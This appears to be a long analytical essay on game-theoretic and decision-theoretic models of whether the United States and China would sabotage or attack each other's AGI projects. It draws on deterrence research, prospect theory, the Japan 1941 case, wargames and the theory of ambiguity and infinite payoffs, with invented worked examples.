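In the models so far, only one state considers attacking. Root lets both the United States and China choose whether to sabotage each other, and adds complications one at a time. The first model is the single-round prisoner's dilemma mentioned earlier, in which both states sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

The next models add "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, then repeated rounds, then preemptive strikes. Root finds that each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the rivalry less stable.

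The table uses invented payoffs, not Root's, to show how this can happen. As before, T is the payoff from striking alone, Q from mutual restraint, P from mutual sabotage and S from being the only victim. The last column shows how sure a state must be of its rival's restraint if the game repeats. Here, the next round counts 90 per cent as much as the current one, and each state either always sabotages or holds back until the other strikes.

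| Game | T | Q | P | S | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage affects only growth | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.07 |
| The only state to strike also gets a wonder weapon | 12 | 6 | 3 | −4 | 0.25 |
| It can also launch a crippling strike | 12 | 6 | 3 | −20 | 0.52 |

In a single round, sabotage is the dominant choice in every row. Repeated rounds make restraint possible, but wonder weapons and crippling strikes make it harder for each state to trust the other to hold back.

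If a breakthrough can be decisive, like the surprise strikes considered earlier, Root's finding that repetition makes matters worse is compatible with the usual result that repetition helps rivals to cooperate. In the second row, restraint fails completely once a surprise attack has more than about a 26 per cent chance of giving the attacker a permanent lead.

The last model adds dangers that accumulate for both states, such as misuse, AI that doesn't do what its developers intended, and the spread of the technology. Root concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. That cooperation has to involve more than leaving each other's projects alone, because restraint alone would let the shared danger keep growing.

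Suppose that a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by 100, and that the chance of one during undisturbed development rises from 1 per cent a round to 4 per cent. Mutual restraint, worth 6 before counting this risk, is then worth 5 at first and 2 later. If agreed limits cut growth from 6 to 5 and the risk to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, they are worth 4.75 at first and 4 later, so both states would come to prefer them as the danger grew. But if mutual sabotage removed the risk altogether, it would still be worth 3, which is more than the later value of mutual restraint. Without an agreement, a growing shared danger could therefore give both states another reason to attack.

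### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash ask what would push a government into a preventive attack over AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework. Each one affects part of the threatened state's calculation:

- **The expected shift in power.** A larger, faster or more lasting shift lowers the value of waiting.
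- **The effectiveness of an attack.** This is p, the chance that force would actually prevent the shift.
- **The cost of an attack.** This is k, including the risk of a general war.
- **The perceived inevitability of conflict.** A government may expect its rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger, which raises m.

The last variable separates a rival's power from its intentions. If a government sees a 90 per cent chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage and a 90 per cent chance that the rival would exploit it, m is 0.81. If the government puts the chance of exploitation at 45 per cent instead, m falls to about 0.4, even though the expected shift in power is the same. Powell's condition for preventive war also depends on both how far power shifts and how much the stronger state will take.

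Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Patell and Guest place this view at the low end of published views and that of Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Delaney's figures do not directly contradict Burdette and Demelash's conclusion, because cyberattacks well short of war could make his second premise true.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps another finding that is harder to reconcile with MAIM. A state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM is mainly about the state that is behind, but a state that already had AGI might have better weapons, which would make its attack more likely to succeed and reduce its losses from retaliation. In the example, suppose the leader's monopoly is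 worth 40 more to it than sharing the technology. With a 90 per cent chance of success and losses of 5, its expected gain from attacking is 31. A weaker state with the same amount at stake, a 40 per cent chance of success and losses of 15 has an expected gain of only 1.

According to the paper, leaders are more likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and even more likely if they also expect change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Clark thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because convincing officials that AI will be immensely powerful could make war more likely.

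If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would hinder that plan. Mazarr sees little sign that either government expects a sudden strategic defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless assume that analysts on both sides understand the stakes, and point out that these analysts' job already includes spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it.

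### Changing the attacker's calculation

Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" lowers the attacker's chance of success, "threaten and respond" increases what it would lose by attacking, and "reassure and reward" makes the status quo more attractive.

For example, the threatened state whose m is 0.8 gains 40 from successful sabotage. Suppose attempting open sabotage lowers its payoff by 15 and has a 60 per cent chance of success, while attempting covert sabotage lowers its payoff by 2 and has a 30 per cent chance. The victim is certain to identify the open attacker but has only a 20 per cent chance of identifying the covert one.

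| Change | Net gain from open sabotage | Net gain from a covert attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 |
| Protection halves the chance of success | −3 | 4 |
| Retaliation would cost an identified attacker another 10 | −1 | 8 |
| Reassurance reduces m to 0.4 | −3 | 4 |
| All three changes | −19 | −1 |

Any one of these changes would deter open sabotage, but only the combination deters the covert attack.

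Protection can mean shooting down missiles, hiding or hardening sites, or building so many that no single loss matters. Frelinger and Mueller make such resilience central to their AGI Rideout strategy. It doesn't depend on anyone believing a threat, but the defender pays for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. Mueller also warns that protection can't deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying. If trying loses the attacker 0.5 and success would gain it 40, the attack is worth trying even when its chance of success is just over 1 per cent.

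The same approach includes striking first at the weapons a rival would use. This can also reduce p, but it could start the war the defender wanted to avoid.

Threatening retaliation may be cheaper than defending every site, and both countries already have forces that could carry it out. But a threat to destroy the attacker's own AI project may not deter an attack, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept losing both projects. The threat therefore has to cover something more valuable, which makes it more dangerous to carry out and harder to believe. Drawing a precise red line can make the threat more believable, although a rival may then feel safe doing anything just short of the line.

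Iran has recently made this kind of threat against AI data centres. In a CNN interview published on 29 November 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-owned AI data centres in the Middle East if President Trump resumed military action, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards had already threatened OpenAI's Stargate project in Abu Dhabi in April, as IBTimes UK's *Americans Beg Iranian Security Chief to 'Do Some Target Practice'* reports. Rezaei was trying to deter an American attack on Iran, so his threat is evidence that states think threatening data centres gives them leverage, but not that they will use force to stop AGI. He predicted an economic crisis worse than the one that began in 1929. Experts interviewed by CNN doubted this, which matters because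 a threat's power to deter depends on how much damage the other side expects.

Even a severe threat deters an attacker much less if the victim is unlikely to identify them. In the table, the penalty is 10, but a covert attacker has only a one in five chance of being identified, so the expected penalty is 2. If better methods of tracing attacks raised that chance to four in five, the expected penalty would be 8. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, which makes them less appealing.

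Reassurance can reduce a rival's fear of what will happen if it doesn't attack, a fear that threats can make worse. In 1941, Japan started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was hopeless, and Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same. The United States could offer to share some technology, be more open about its projects or develop AI jointly with Chinese firms. Mueller expects benefits to work best if they continue only while the other side behaves well. He also cautions that reputations change slowly, and that a rival will usually give more weight to actions than to words.

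Hendrycks and Khoja have little faith in assurances, writing that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks that trust can be built deliberately. Partial trust is enough in the example, where reducing m from 0.8 to 0.4 makes open sabotage a losing choice even though the threatened state still has serious doubts about the leader.

### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

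The three approaches can work against each other. Sharing technology may calm a rival but can also help it attack. Forces able to retaliate may look like forces preparing to strike first. This tension is greatest for protection, because a state that hardens its AI projects against attack also makes them harder for a worried rival to stop.

Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain exposed enough for sabotage to work, and advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should favour remote data centres, where an attack would kill fewer people, and oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Burdette and Demelash instead recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with plenty of spare capacity. Mazarr combines such resilience with promises not to attack and continued investment in AI, so that neither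 side falls decisively behind. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the nuclear peace, which rested on each side's inability to gain from a first strike. Mueller doubts that the United States could make itself vulnerable enough to reassure China, because the American AI industry is large and belongs to many private companies.

Which policy is better depends on what each would lead to, and Delaney compares three possible outcomes. In one, sabotage leads to nuclear war. In another, it leads to a negotiated slowdown, which gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In the third, China doesn't attack and the United States builds superintelligence alone.

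Suppose that a future led by the United States is worth 1 if the AI is safe, and a nuclear war or unsafe AI is worth 0. The chance of making the AI safe is 40 per cent in a race and 80 per cent after a slowdown. If a future shared with China is also worth 1, threatening sabotage is better than an unopposed race as long as the chance that the threat leads to nuclear war is below 50 per cent. If the shared future is worth only 0.6, the limit falls to 17 per cent. If a race instead had a 70 per cent chance of producing safe AI, the limit would be 12.5 per cent when the two futures were equally good. With the shared future worth 0.6, the threat would be worse than the race even if it carried no risk of war.

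People who agree on the military facts can disagree about whether to harden a data centre. Delaney thinks they should still be able to agree on research into verification, because both countries would need it to enforce a slowdown if they ever wanted one.

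## How real states and leaders choose

Forecasts about sabotage and preventive attack assume that governments weigh odds and outcomes roughly as the formulas describe. Political scientists have tested that assumption against nearly two centuries of wars and crises, and psychologists have developed a rival account of how people choose under risk.

### Who starts wars

The strong statistical support Bueno de Mesquita reported in 1980 came from records of serious threats, military interventions and wars, and from 17 known attempts at deterrence. In *The War Trap*, 76 per cent of the states that started a conflict had a positive expected utility by his measure, compared with 14 per cent of those that didn't.

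Entropic Thoughts calculates a hit rate of 85 per cent from these two figures, which is roughly the chance that a state with a positive expected utility was the one that started a given war. The share of initiators that behaved as the theory requires is a different figure, 76 per cent, so about one in four attacked when, by Bueno de Mesquita's measure, they had no reason to.

A simpler rule, that strong states attack weak ones, might do nearly as well as the theory. Alliances don't affect the theory's predictions when only two countries are involved, so its success in those cases mainly supports the simpler rule. The theory's account of what states want affects its predictions only when other countries might join in.

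That account uses alliances to measure agreement between states, but states also sign alliances for many other reasons. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and were at war less than two years later. If the errors in the measure are random, they usually blur a real relationship instead of creating a false one, so a theory that succeeds with crude data should do better with good data. The errors aren't random if states choose their allies because they expect a particular war, since the alliance data then already contain part of the forecast.

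In *The War Trap Revisited*, Bueno de Mesquita (1985) largely dropped the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss, and reproduced several earlier results using annual figures for national power. In *Reason and War*, Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman (1986) estimated what a state could expect if it left existing policies unchallenged, which the original theory had set at zero. They also replaced the yes-or-no prediction of war with a probability that rises with the leaders' expected gain.

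Neither revision deals with the choice of cases. A list of wars can show which side attacked, but not why most pairs of states remain at peace. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman later tested the theory in *War and Reason* on 707 dyad-years (one pair of states observed for one year), all from Europe between 1816 and 1970. Bennett and Stam applied the same methods to the whole international system from 1816 to 1984, the period that *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war* also covers. They found support for the theory among "politically relevant" pairs, which usually means neighbours and pairs that include a major power, but the relationship was less clear among all pairs of states.

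An analyst can reasonably leave out pairs such as Chad and Uruguay, which have nothing to fight about, and would clearly keep the United States and China. But the analyst then has to know beforehand which states have a serious quarrel, and the theory doesn't supply that.

Another test is whether the states that start wars win them. Lindley and Schildkraut found that initiators won more than 70 per cent of wars before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. The decline may reflect a growing tendency to miscalculate, but it doesn't prove one, because a state with a poor enough status quo can be right to attack even with a one-in-three chance of winning. To show that leaders miscalculated, a historian would need to know what they expected from peace as well as how the war ended.

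### The crises that never happened

Deterrence is harder to test than war because its successes leave little evidence. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, built an expected-utility model of cases in which one state threatens another and a third state, the defender, tries to protect the target. They tested it on 54 cases from 1900 to 1980. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the target and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference.

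By 1988 Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected 58 crises and judged that deterrence had succeeded in 34 of them, or 59 per cent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same crises and accepted only ten as cases of deterrence, with at most two successes. Both pairs used the same definition of deterrence, but they disagreed about how to tell whether a state had really meant to attack, or a defender to fight.

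Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as troop movements and official statements. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many purposes, and wanted documents and other historical evidence of intent. Huth and Russett replied that using such evidence required a rule fixed without reference to how each crisis ended, and that their critics had never written one down. Their worry is fair, because a historian who knows that no attack came can easily conclude that nobody had planned one, and so remove a case of successful deterrence from the list.

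Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that the dispute over coding obscured a deeper problem. A crisis enters the data only after a challenger has decided to make a threat, and that decision depends on what it expects the defender to do. Leaders who threaten and then back down suffer politically at home, which Fearon calls an audience cost. A state looking only for easy gains will therefore avoid a target whose defender seems likely to fight. The challengers that go ahead are mostly those that want what is at stake enough to risk war.

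Suppose that 100 states are each tempted to attack a small neighbour, and compare what happens when that neighbour has a powerful ally and when it doesn't:

| | No ally | Powerful ally |
|---|---|---|
| States that make a threat | 60 | 12 |
| States that back down when a defender responds | 40 | 2 |
| States that attack | 20 | 10 |
| Apparent success rate of deterrence | 67% | 17% |

In these invented figures, the alliance halves the number of attacks. A researcher who studied only crises would miss most of this benefit, which comes before any crisis begins, and would conclude that alliances undermine deterrence.

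Fearon finds the pattern in two German decisions. In 1903, Germany was using gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, and its diplomats thought American resistance highly unlikely. When Theodore Roosevelt massed warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, even though the threat was not a very credible sign that the United States would fight. In July 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently thought Russia was as likely as not to intervene if Austria attacked Serbia, but he backed Austria anyway. Russia's mobilisation then convinced Berlin that Russia would fight, but it didn't change German policy, because Bethmann had already accepted that risk. The estimate of even odds comes from his assistant's account of a private conversation, so the case is only suggestive.

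The reversal appears only when researchers compare different crises. Fearon still expects a more credible threat to deter better within a single crisis. His criticism doesn't refute the expected-utility account of the attacker's choice, but researchers can't determine whether that account is right from the success rates they had used to support or attack it.

Later tests modelled more of the interaction. In *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) based their statistical model on a game in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs. They found that alliances, nuclear weapons, trade and the balance of forces all influence the decisions of attackers and defenders. Many of their results contradict earlier ones. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett examined 97 deterrence encounters between great powers from 1816 to 1984. They found considerable support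 for deterrence theory and none for structural realism, which explains conflict by how power is distributed among states. Both studies begin once a confrontation is under way, so they leave out possible attacks that no state ever threatened.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory starts from the finding that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. *Prospect Theory in International Relations* quotes the political scientist Jack Levy on a typical experiment. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, 80 per cent of people took the certain sum, although the gamble was worth $3,200 on average. When the same amounts were losses, 92 per cent chose the gamble, although it lost more on average.

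In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is often what they have now. Each extra unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In their 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x feels like x raised to the power 0.88, and a loss of x feels like −2.25 times that amount. They also adjusted the probabilities, but the example below omits that step.

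In a hypothetical case, a state's position was worth 60 until recently. If the state does nothing, its position will be worth 40. If it escalates, it has an even chance of returning to 60 and an even chance of falling to 18. These numbers measure something material, such as income or territory. They can't be payoffs derived from a standard gamble, because those would already include the state's attitude to risk.

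Escalation leaves the state with 39 on average, so it should accept 40. But suppose its leaders still consider 60 their rightful position. Doing nothing is then a sure loss of 20, and escalation is a 50 per cent chance of losing 42. Since 20 to the power 0.88 is 14.0 and 42 to the same power is 26.8, the sure loss feels like −2.25 × 14.0 = −31.4 and the gamble like ½ × (−2.25 × 26.8) = −30.2. The leaders choose the gamble, even though it loses 21 on average.

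Now suppose they have come to accept 40 as normal. If they do nothing, they neither gain nor lose, while escalation offers an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 22. The gain feels like 14.0 and the loss like −34.2, which average −10.1, so they do not escalate.

| How the leaders judge the outcomes | Chance of success needed to escalate |
|---|---|
| By their average value | 0.52 |
| As losses from the old position of 60 | 0.48 |
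| As gains and losses from the present position of 40 | 0.71 |

A satisfied state therefore has a strong bias towards the status quo, while a state that sees itself as declining has a slight bias towards escalation. Accepting a loss moves the threshold nineteen points from the average-value figure, but refusing to accept it moves the threshold only four. On these figures, prospect theory gives more reason to expect caution from satisfied states than reckless gambles from declining ones.

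Expected utility theory can explain part of this. Levy later argued that it easily accommodates loss aversion and the switch from caution to gambling, because a utility curve can bend one way above the present position and the other way below it. The theory has more difficulty explaining the last two rows of the table, where the facts are identical but the leaders choose differently depending on how they see them.

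Levy's main caution is that the laboratory findings may not apply to governments, a doubt he considers much more serious than any about the experiments themselves. The experiments mostly involve individuals making isolated choices with modest stakes and stated odds, whereas a cabinet deciding on war acts as a group, with enormous stakes, against an opponent who responds.

### Japan in 1941

Prospect theorists often cite Japan's decision to attack the United States because its odds of winning were so poor. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of the Japanese leaders' deliberations and found results consistent with the theory. Their study partly meets Levy's objection because it examines a real group deciding under very high stakes.

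Japan's poor alternatives offer a plainer explanation. Jeffrey Record, a defence analyst, argues that the decision to go to war makes sense only in light of Japan's other options in the autumn of 1941, which were economic suffocation or the surrender of its empire on the Asian mainland. Japan depended almost entirely on imported American oil, as HistoryNet notes, and the United States had cut off the supply that summer. If a compromise peace that left Japan its empire is valued at 100, withdrawal at 20 and defeat at 0, and 5 is subtracted for fighting whatever the outcome, attacking is the better choice when the chance of such a peace is above 25 per cent. Leaders who thought that chance was 30 per cent could have chosen war without any unusual feelings about losses.

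It is hard to separate these explanations using the transcripts, because leaders who expect their country's position to get worse will talk about losses under either one. The hardliners' argument against withdrawing from China is more revealing. According to Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Eri Hotta's history of the decision, they said withdrawal would dishonour the sacrifices Japan had already made. Those sacrifices would not affect a calculation about the future, since the soldiers were dead whether Japan withdrew or not. The argument suggests that these leaders regarded the empire Japan had fought for as theirs, and compared withdrawal with keeping it.

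It could also mean that they valued honour for its own sake, or feared their own officers, some of whom had assassinated a prime minister in 1932. Either motive would lead them to value withdrawal less in an ordinary calculation.

The worsening status quo explains the timing of Japan's attack better than loss aversion does. Japan's oil stocks were shrinking, so every month of delay reduced its ability to fight, which would have mattered even to a government that wasn't loss-averse. Loss aversion is more useful for explaining Japan's earlier refusal to leave China, which made the status quo look so hopeless. Even there, historians have to choose among several possible reference points. Hotta stresses the leaders' resentment at being treated as a second-rate power, which implies that they were comparing Japan with a status it had never held. An analyst who picks the reference point after the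 event can make almost any gamble look like an attempt to avoid a loss.

### Is a state one chooser?

Japan's leaders disagreed among themselves, and a divided government may have no consistent preferences at all. Imagine a cabinet with three factions of equal size, which is deciding whether to wait, sabotage a rival's AI project or attack it openly:

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
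|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | Wait | Sabotage | Attack |
| Moderates | Sabotage | Attack | Wait |
| Hawks | Attack | Wait | Sabotage |

The hawks think that sabotage would provoke the rival without stopping it, so they would rather wait than sabotage. Each faction's ranking is sensible, yet a majority prefers waiting to sabotage, a majority prefers sabotage to attack, and a majority prefers attack to waiting. No set of payoffs can represent the cabinet's preferences, because each option would need a higher number than the next, and the last would need a higher number than the first.

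The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. If the cabinet first votes between waiting and sabotage, and then between the winner and attack, it attacks. If it first votes between sabotage and attack, and then between the winner and waiting, it waits. To predict the decision, a foreign intelligence service that knew every minister's views would also need to know who sets the agenda.

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) is the best-known account of how much a state's inner workings can affect its choices. It explains the Cuban missile crisis in three ways: as a contest between two rational states, as the output of large organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles in secrecy, then built the sites in plain view of American spy planes. This is hard to explain as one player's strategy, but easier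 to explain if the construction crews were following their standard procedures.

Routines affected the American side too. The Air Force told President Kennedy it could not be certain that an air strike would destroy all the missiles, which strengthened the case for a blockade. According to Allison, this estimate of p was low partly because a manual classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts who re-examined the question in the second week thought a limited strike had much better prospects.

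A leader's payoffs can differ greatly from the country's, as Kennedy's supposed fear of impeachment suggests. Suppose that in the state from the earlier examples, which had a threshold of 72 per cent, doing nothing would probably lose the president the next election. The status quo might then be worth 20 to the president instead of 60. The president also personally bears little of the war's cost, say 5 instead of 15. With these payoffs, the president's threshold is 17 per cent. Some scholars of war describe such a leader as gambling for resurrection. The same domestic pressure can also make threats more believable, because it creates Fearon's audience costs.

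Modellers have a good answer to much of this. The theory requires only that a state's choices be consistent enough for a single set of payoffs to describe them. A president who hears a divided cabinet and then decides alone can satisfy that condition. So can a bureaucracy that always follows the same routines, though its payoffs may look strange. A selfish leader isn't a problem either, as long as the analyst uses the leader's payoffs to predict behaviour and the country's to judge it.

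Analysts have to check consistency against more than one decision, because payoffs inferred from a single choice will always fit that choice. Bueno de Mesquita's alliance data have faults, but they avoid this circularity because he measured what states wanted separately from their decisions to fight. Nobody has an equivalent record for AI, where governments have not yet faced the choice that the models describe.

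### Games as a substitute for history

Researchers have begun to fill that gap by having people play the two governments. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about whether competitors in the race to AGI would attack parts of each other's AI industry, using cyberattacks, military force or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft. An attacker could be trying to secure its own lead or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first. The designers want to learn when players resort to such attacks, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents what it learned from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses.

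In the game Intelligence Rising, teams usually play two governments and two technology companies for four to five hours. Teams whose governments fall behind sometimes resort to military action, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

The other is Cyber Surprise, a RAND exercise that six groups played in 2025 as members of the committee that advises the US president in emergencies. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes a scenario in which China has built an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, and America's long-standing access to Chinese networks starts to disappear. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and the evidence suggests but doesn't prove that Beijing is responsible.

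Many players argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it vanished, and several spoke of "use-it-or-lose-it". They were willing to do this with little reliable information about what the system could do, how advanced comparable American models were, or even whether the Chinese government was behind the attacks.

Their reaction has the same two explanations as Japan's. The players may have hated losing an advantage they had come to see as normal. Or they may have reasoned that sabotage would soon become impossible, so acting early made sense despite the risk of retaliation. Unlike history, a game can test these explanations separately. Its designers could give every group the same forecasts and options, but tell half of them that America had long had access to Chinese networks and the other half that it had gained access only the week before. If the first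 half attacked much more often, the reference point would explain the difference.

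## Unknown probabilities, extreme stakes and missing options

A government with steady preferences and no attachment to lost positions may still be unable to compare the status quo with escalation. It may not know the probabilities, the stakes may be too large for expected utility calculations, or the model may omit its best option. Some of these problems arise in the theory of rational choice itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and infinite value among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences.

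### When nobody knows the odds

Bueno de Mesquita could check his estimates against past wars, but there is no comparable record of attacks meant to stop AGI.

In the earlier example, escalation is worth 90p − 5 and the status quo 60, so p* is 0.72. Suppose that credible estimates of p range from 0.4 to 0.9. Escalation is then worth between 31 and 76, so the test can't determine which option is better. The status quo is better at the midpoint, 0.65, but using the midpoint assumes that p is equally likely to lie above or below it, which is also unknown.

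In 1961, a year after his analysis of nuclear attack, Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the player chooses between bets:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
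| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. No set of probabilities fits both choices, so these people can't be maximising expected utility. Many stood by their answers after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict, including Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate.

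Ellsberg called a person's information ambiguous when it is too thin, unreliable or contradictory to support much confidence in any estimate. He expected to find such ambiguity in the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A conflict over AGI could involve all three at once.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. The oldest, maximin, picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. A later version looks at the worst credible probability instead. Leonid Hurwicz's rule mixes the best and worst cases in proportion to the chooser's optimism. Ellsberg's mixes the best estimate with the worst credible case, giving the estimate more weight the more the chooser trusts it. Applied to the example, with 0.8 as the best estimate of p, they give:

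| Rule | Value of escalation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −5 | Status quo |
| Worst credible probability | 31 | Status quo |
| Hurwicz, best and worst credible probabilities weighted equally | 53.5 | Status quo |
| Ellsberg, 50 per cent weight on the best estimate | 49 | Status quo |
| Ellsberg, 90 per cent weight on the best estimate | 63.4 | Escalate |

Most of these rules favour peace, but only because the example treats the value of the status quo as known. Ellsberg noted that his rule often favours current policy, and that people may be confident in what they already do because they ignore "some treacherous possibilities". A state watching a rival's AI programme may be just as unsure about its future under peace. In the example, the status quo was worth 70 if the present balance lasted and 20 if the rival came to dominate. If credible estimates of the chance of domination range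 from 10 to 90 per cent, peace could be worth as little as 25. A government that judges both options by their worst credible probabilities would then attack, since attacking is worth 31 on that basis.

Caution favours peace even less when a government does not know how its rival will behave. In the assurance game with payoffs of 60, 45, 20 and 0, the worst result of waiting is being struck, worth 0, while the worst result of striking is mutual war, worth 20. A government that follows maximin therefore strikes, although both states like peace best.

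Followers of Savage, usually called Bayesians, reply that a government can't avoid acting on a probability, even if it refuses to state one. It acts as though p were at least 0.72 if it attacks, and no higher than 0.72 if it holds back. They also object that rules like Ellsberg's count the bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already allows for them.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, uses a pair of bets to argue that rational people need precise probabilities. One bet loses $10 if a certain claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The other does the reverse. Taking both gains $5 whatever happens, so turning both down would be foolish. Yet someone whose probability for the claim is a wide range could think it acceptable to refuse each bet as it is offered. Elga quotes Scott Sturgeon, who disagrees and holds that fuzzy evidence "warrants at best a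 fuzzy attitude".

The Bayesian reply is right about a single decision, because any one choice between attack and peace fits some value of p. Ellsberg needed two choices to find a contradiction. But the reply doesn't tell the government which value to adopt. Two cabinets with the same intelligence reports could settle on 0.65 and 0.8, and only the second would attack. An outside analyst has no grounds for calling either cabinet irrational, and so can't firmly predict which choice a government will make.

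Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, suggests that a rational chooser should seek robustness rather than avoid ambiguity. Here, a robust option would be one that does tolerably well across the credible range. For a state with estimates from 0.4 to 0.9, that might mean hardening its own networks or delaying a decision until it has better intelligence. A model limited to the status quo and escalation includes neither option.

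### The jackpot jinx

Large stakes might seem to make the probabilities matter less. The online essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* takes this idea to its limit to argue against the deterrence scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. In the essay's model, each state can cooperate by developing AI in a moderate, controlled way, race for superintelligence, or sabotage its rival. The winner of the race may receive an infinite payoff, while the other state receives β, which can range from about −100 to almost the winner's payoff. The essay concludes that racing always beats cooperating, so the threat of sabotage produces an unstable arms race instead of deterrence.

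Suppose that a racing state has a chance q of the jackpot and otherwise loses C. Its expected utility is

q × ∞ − (1 − q) × C = ∞

for any q above zero and any finite C. A one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify a ruinous war, and sabotage that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would deter nobody.

The same arithmetic undermines the essay's conclusion. If controlled development has *any* chance of eventually leading to superintelligence, cooperating also has infinite expected value, so racing is no better. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, illustrate the problem with three coin tosses that all have an infinite payoff on heads. Tails brings 10,000 in the first, nothing in the second and a loss of 10,000 in the third. Anyone would prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, but all three have the same infinite expected utility.

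The jackpot essay's conclusion depends on treating the jackpot as infinitely good but disaster as only finitely bad. The essay describes superintelligence as a spectrum running from the death of everyone to superabundance, but the scale in its nuclear example puts death at −100. If human extinction were worth −∞ instead, a race with some chance of each outcome would be worth ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, whether the chance of extinction was 90 per cent or one in a million. If extinction were infinitely bad and the jackpot were finite, no state should race, however small the chance of extinction.

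### Why expected utility theory excludes infinite payoffs

A standard gamble can't be used to derive an infinite payoff. The method requires some probability of the best outcome that makes the gamble exactly as good as the middle outcome, here the status quo. The continuity axiom is the assumption that such a probability exists. If the best outcome has an infinite payoff, any probability of it above zero makes the gamble better than the status quo, and a probability of zero leaves only the worst outcome, so no probability makes the gamble and the status quo equally good.

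*The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) quotes an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which continuity requires a better option to remain preferable if it carries a sufficiently small risk of death. People often accept such risks, for example when they cross a busy road to save a few cents on milk, even though the requirement can sound callous.

Some theorists would keep infinite values and give up continuity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) sets out a system in which infinite expected values come in different sizes. Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, which include an infinite number ω (omega) that obeys ordinary arithmetic, so that 0.9ω is more than 0.5ω and ω − ω is zero. Suppose that the jackpot is worth ω and extinction −ω. Leaving aside finite amounts, a race with a 50 per cent chance of the jackpot and a 30 per cent chance of extinction is worth 0.2ω. Slower,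 joint development with a 40 per cent chance of the jackpot and a 5 per cent chance of extinction is worth 0.35ω, so the states should cooperate even though racing gives a higher chance of the jackpot.

Chen and Rubio reach a similar conclusion about Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite heavenly reward makes religious belief rational however unlikely God's existence is. They find the wager mathematically coherent but deny that it should persuade everyone, because the right choice for each person still depends on how probable that person thinks the alternatives are.

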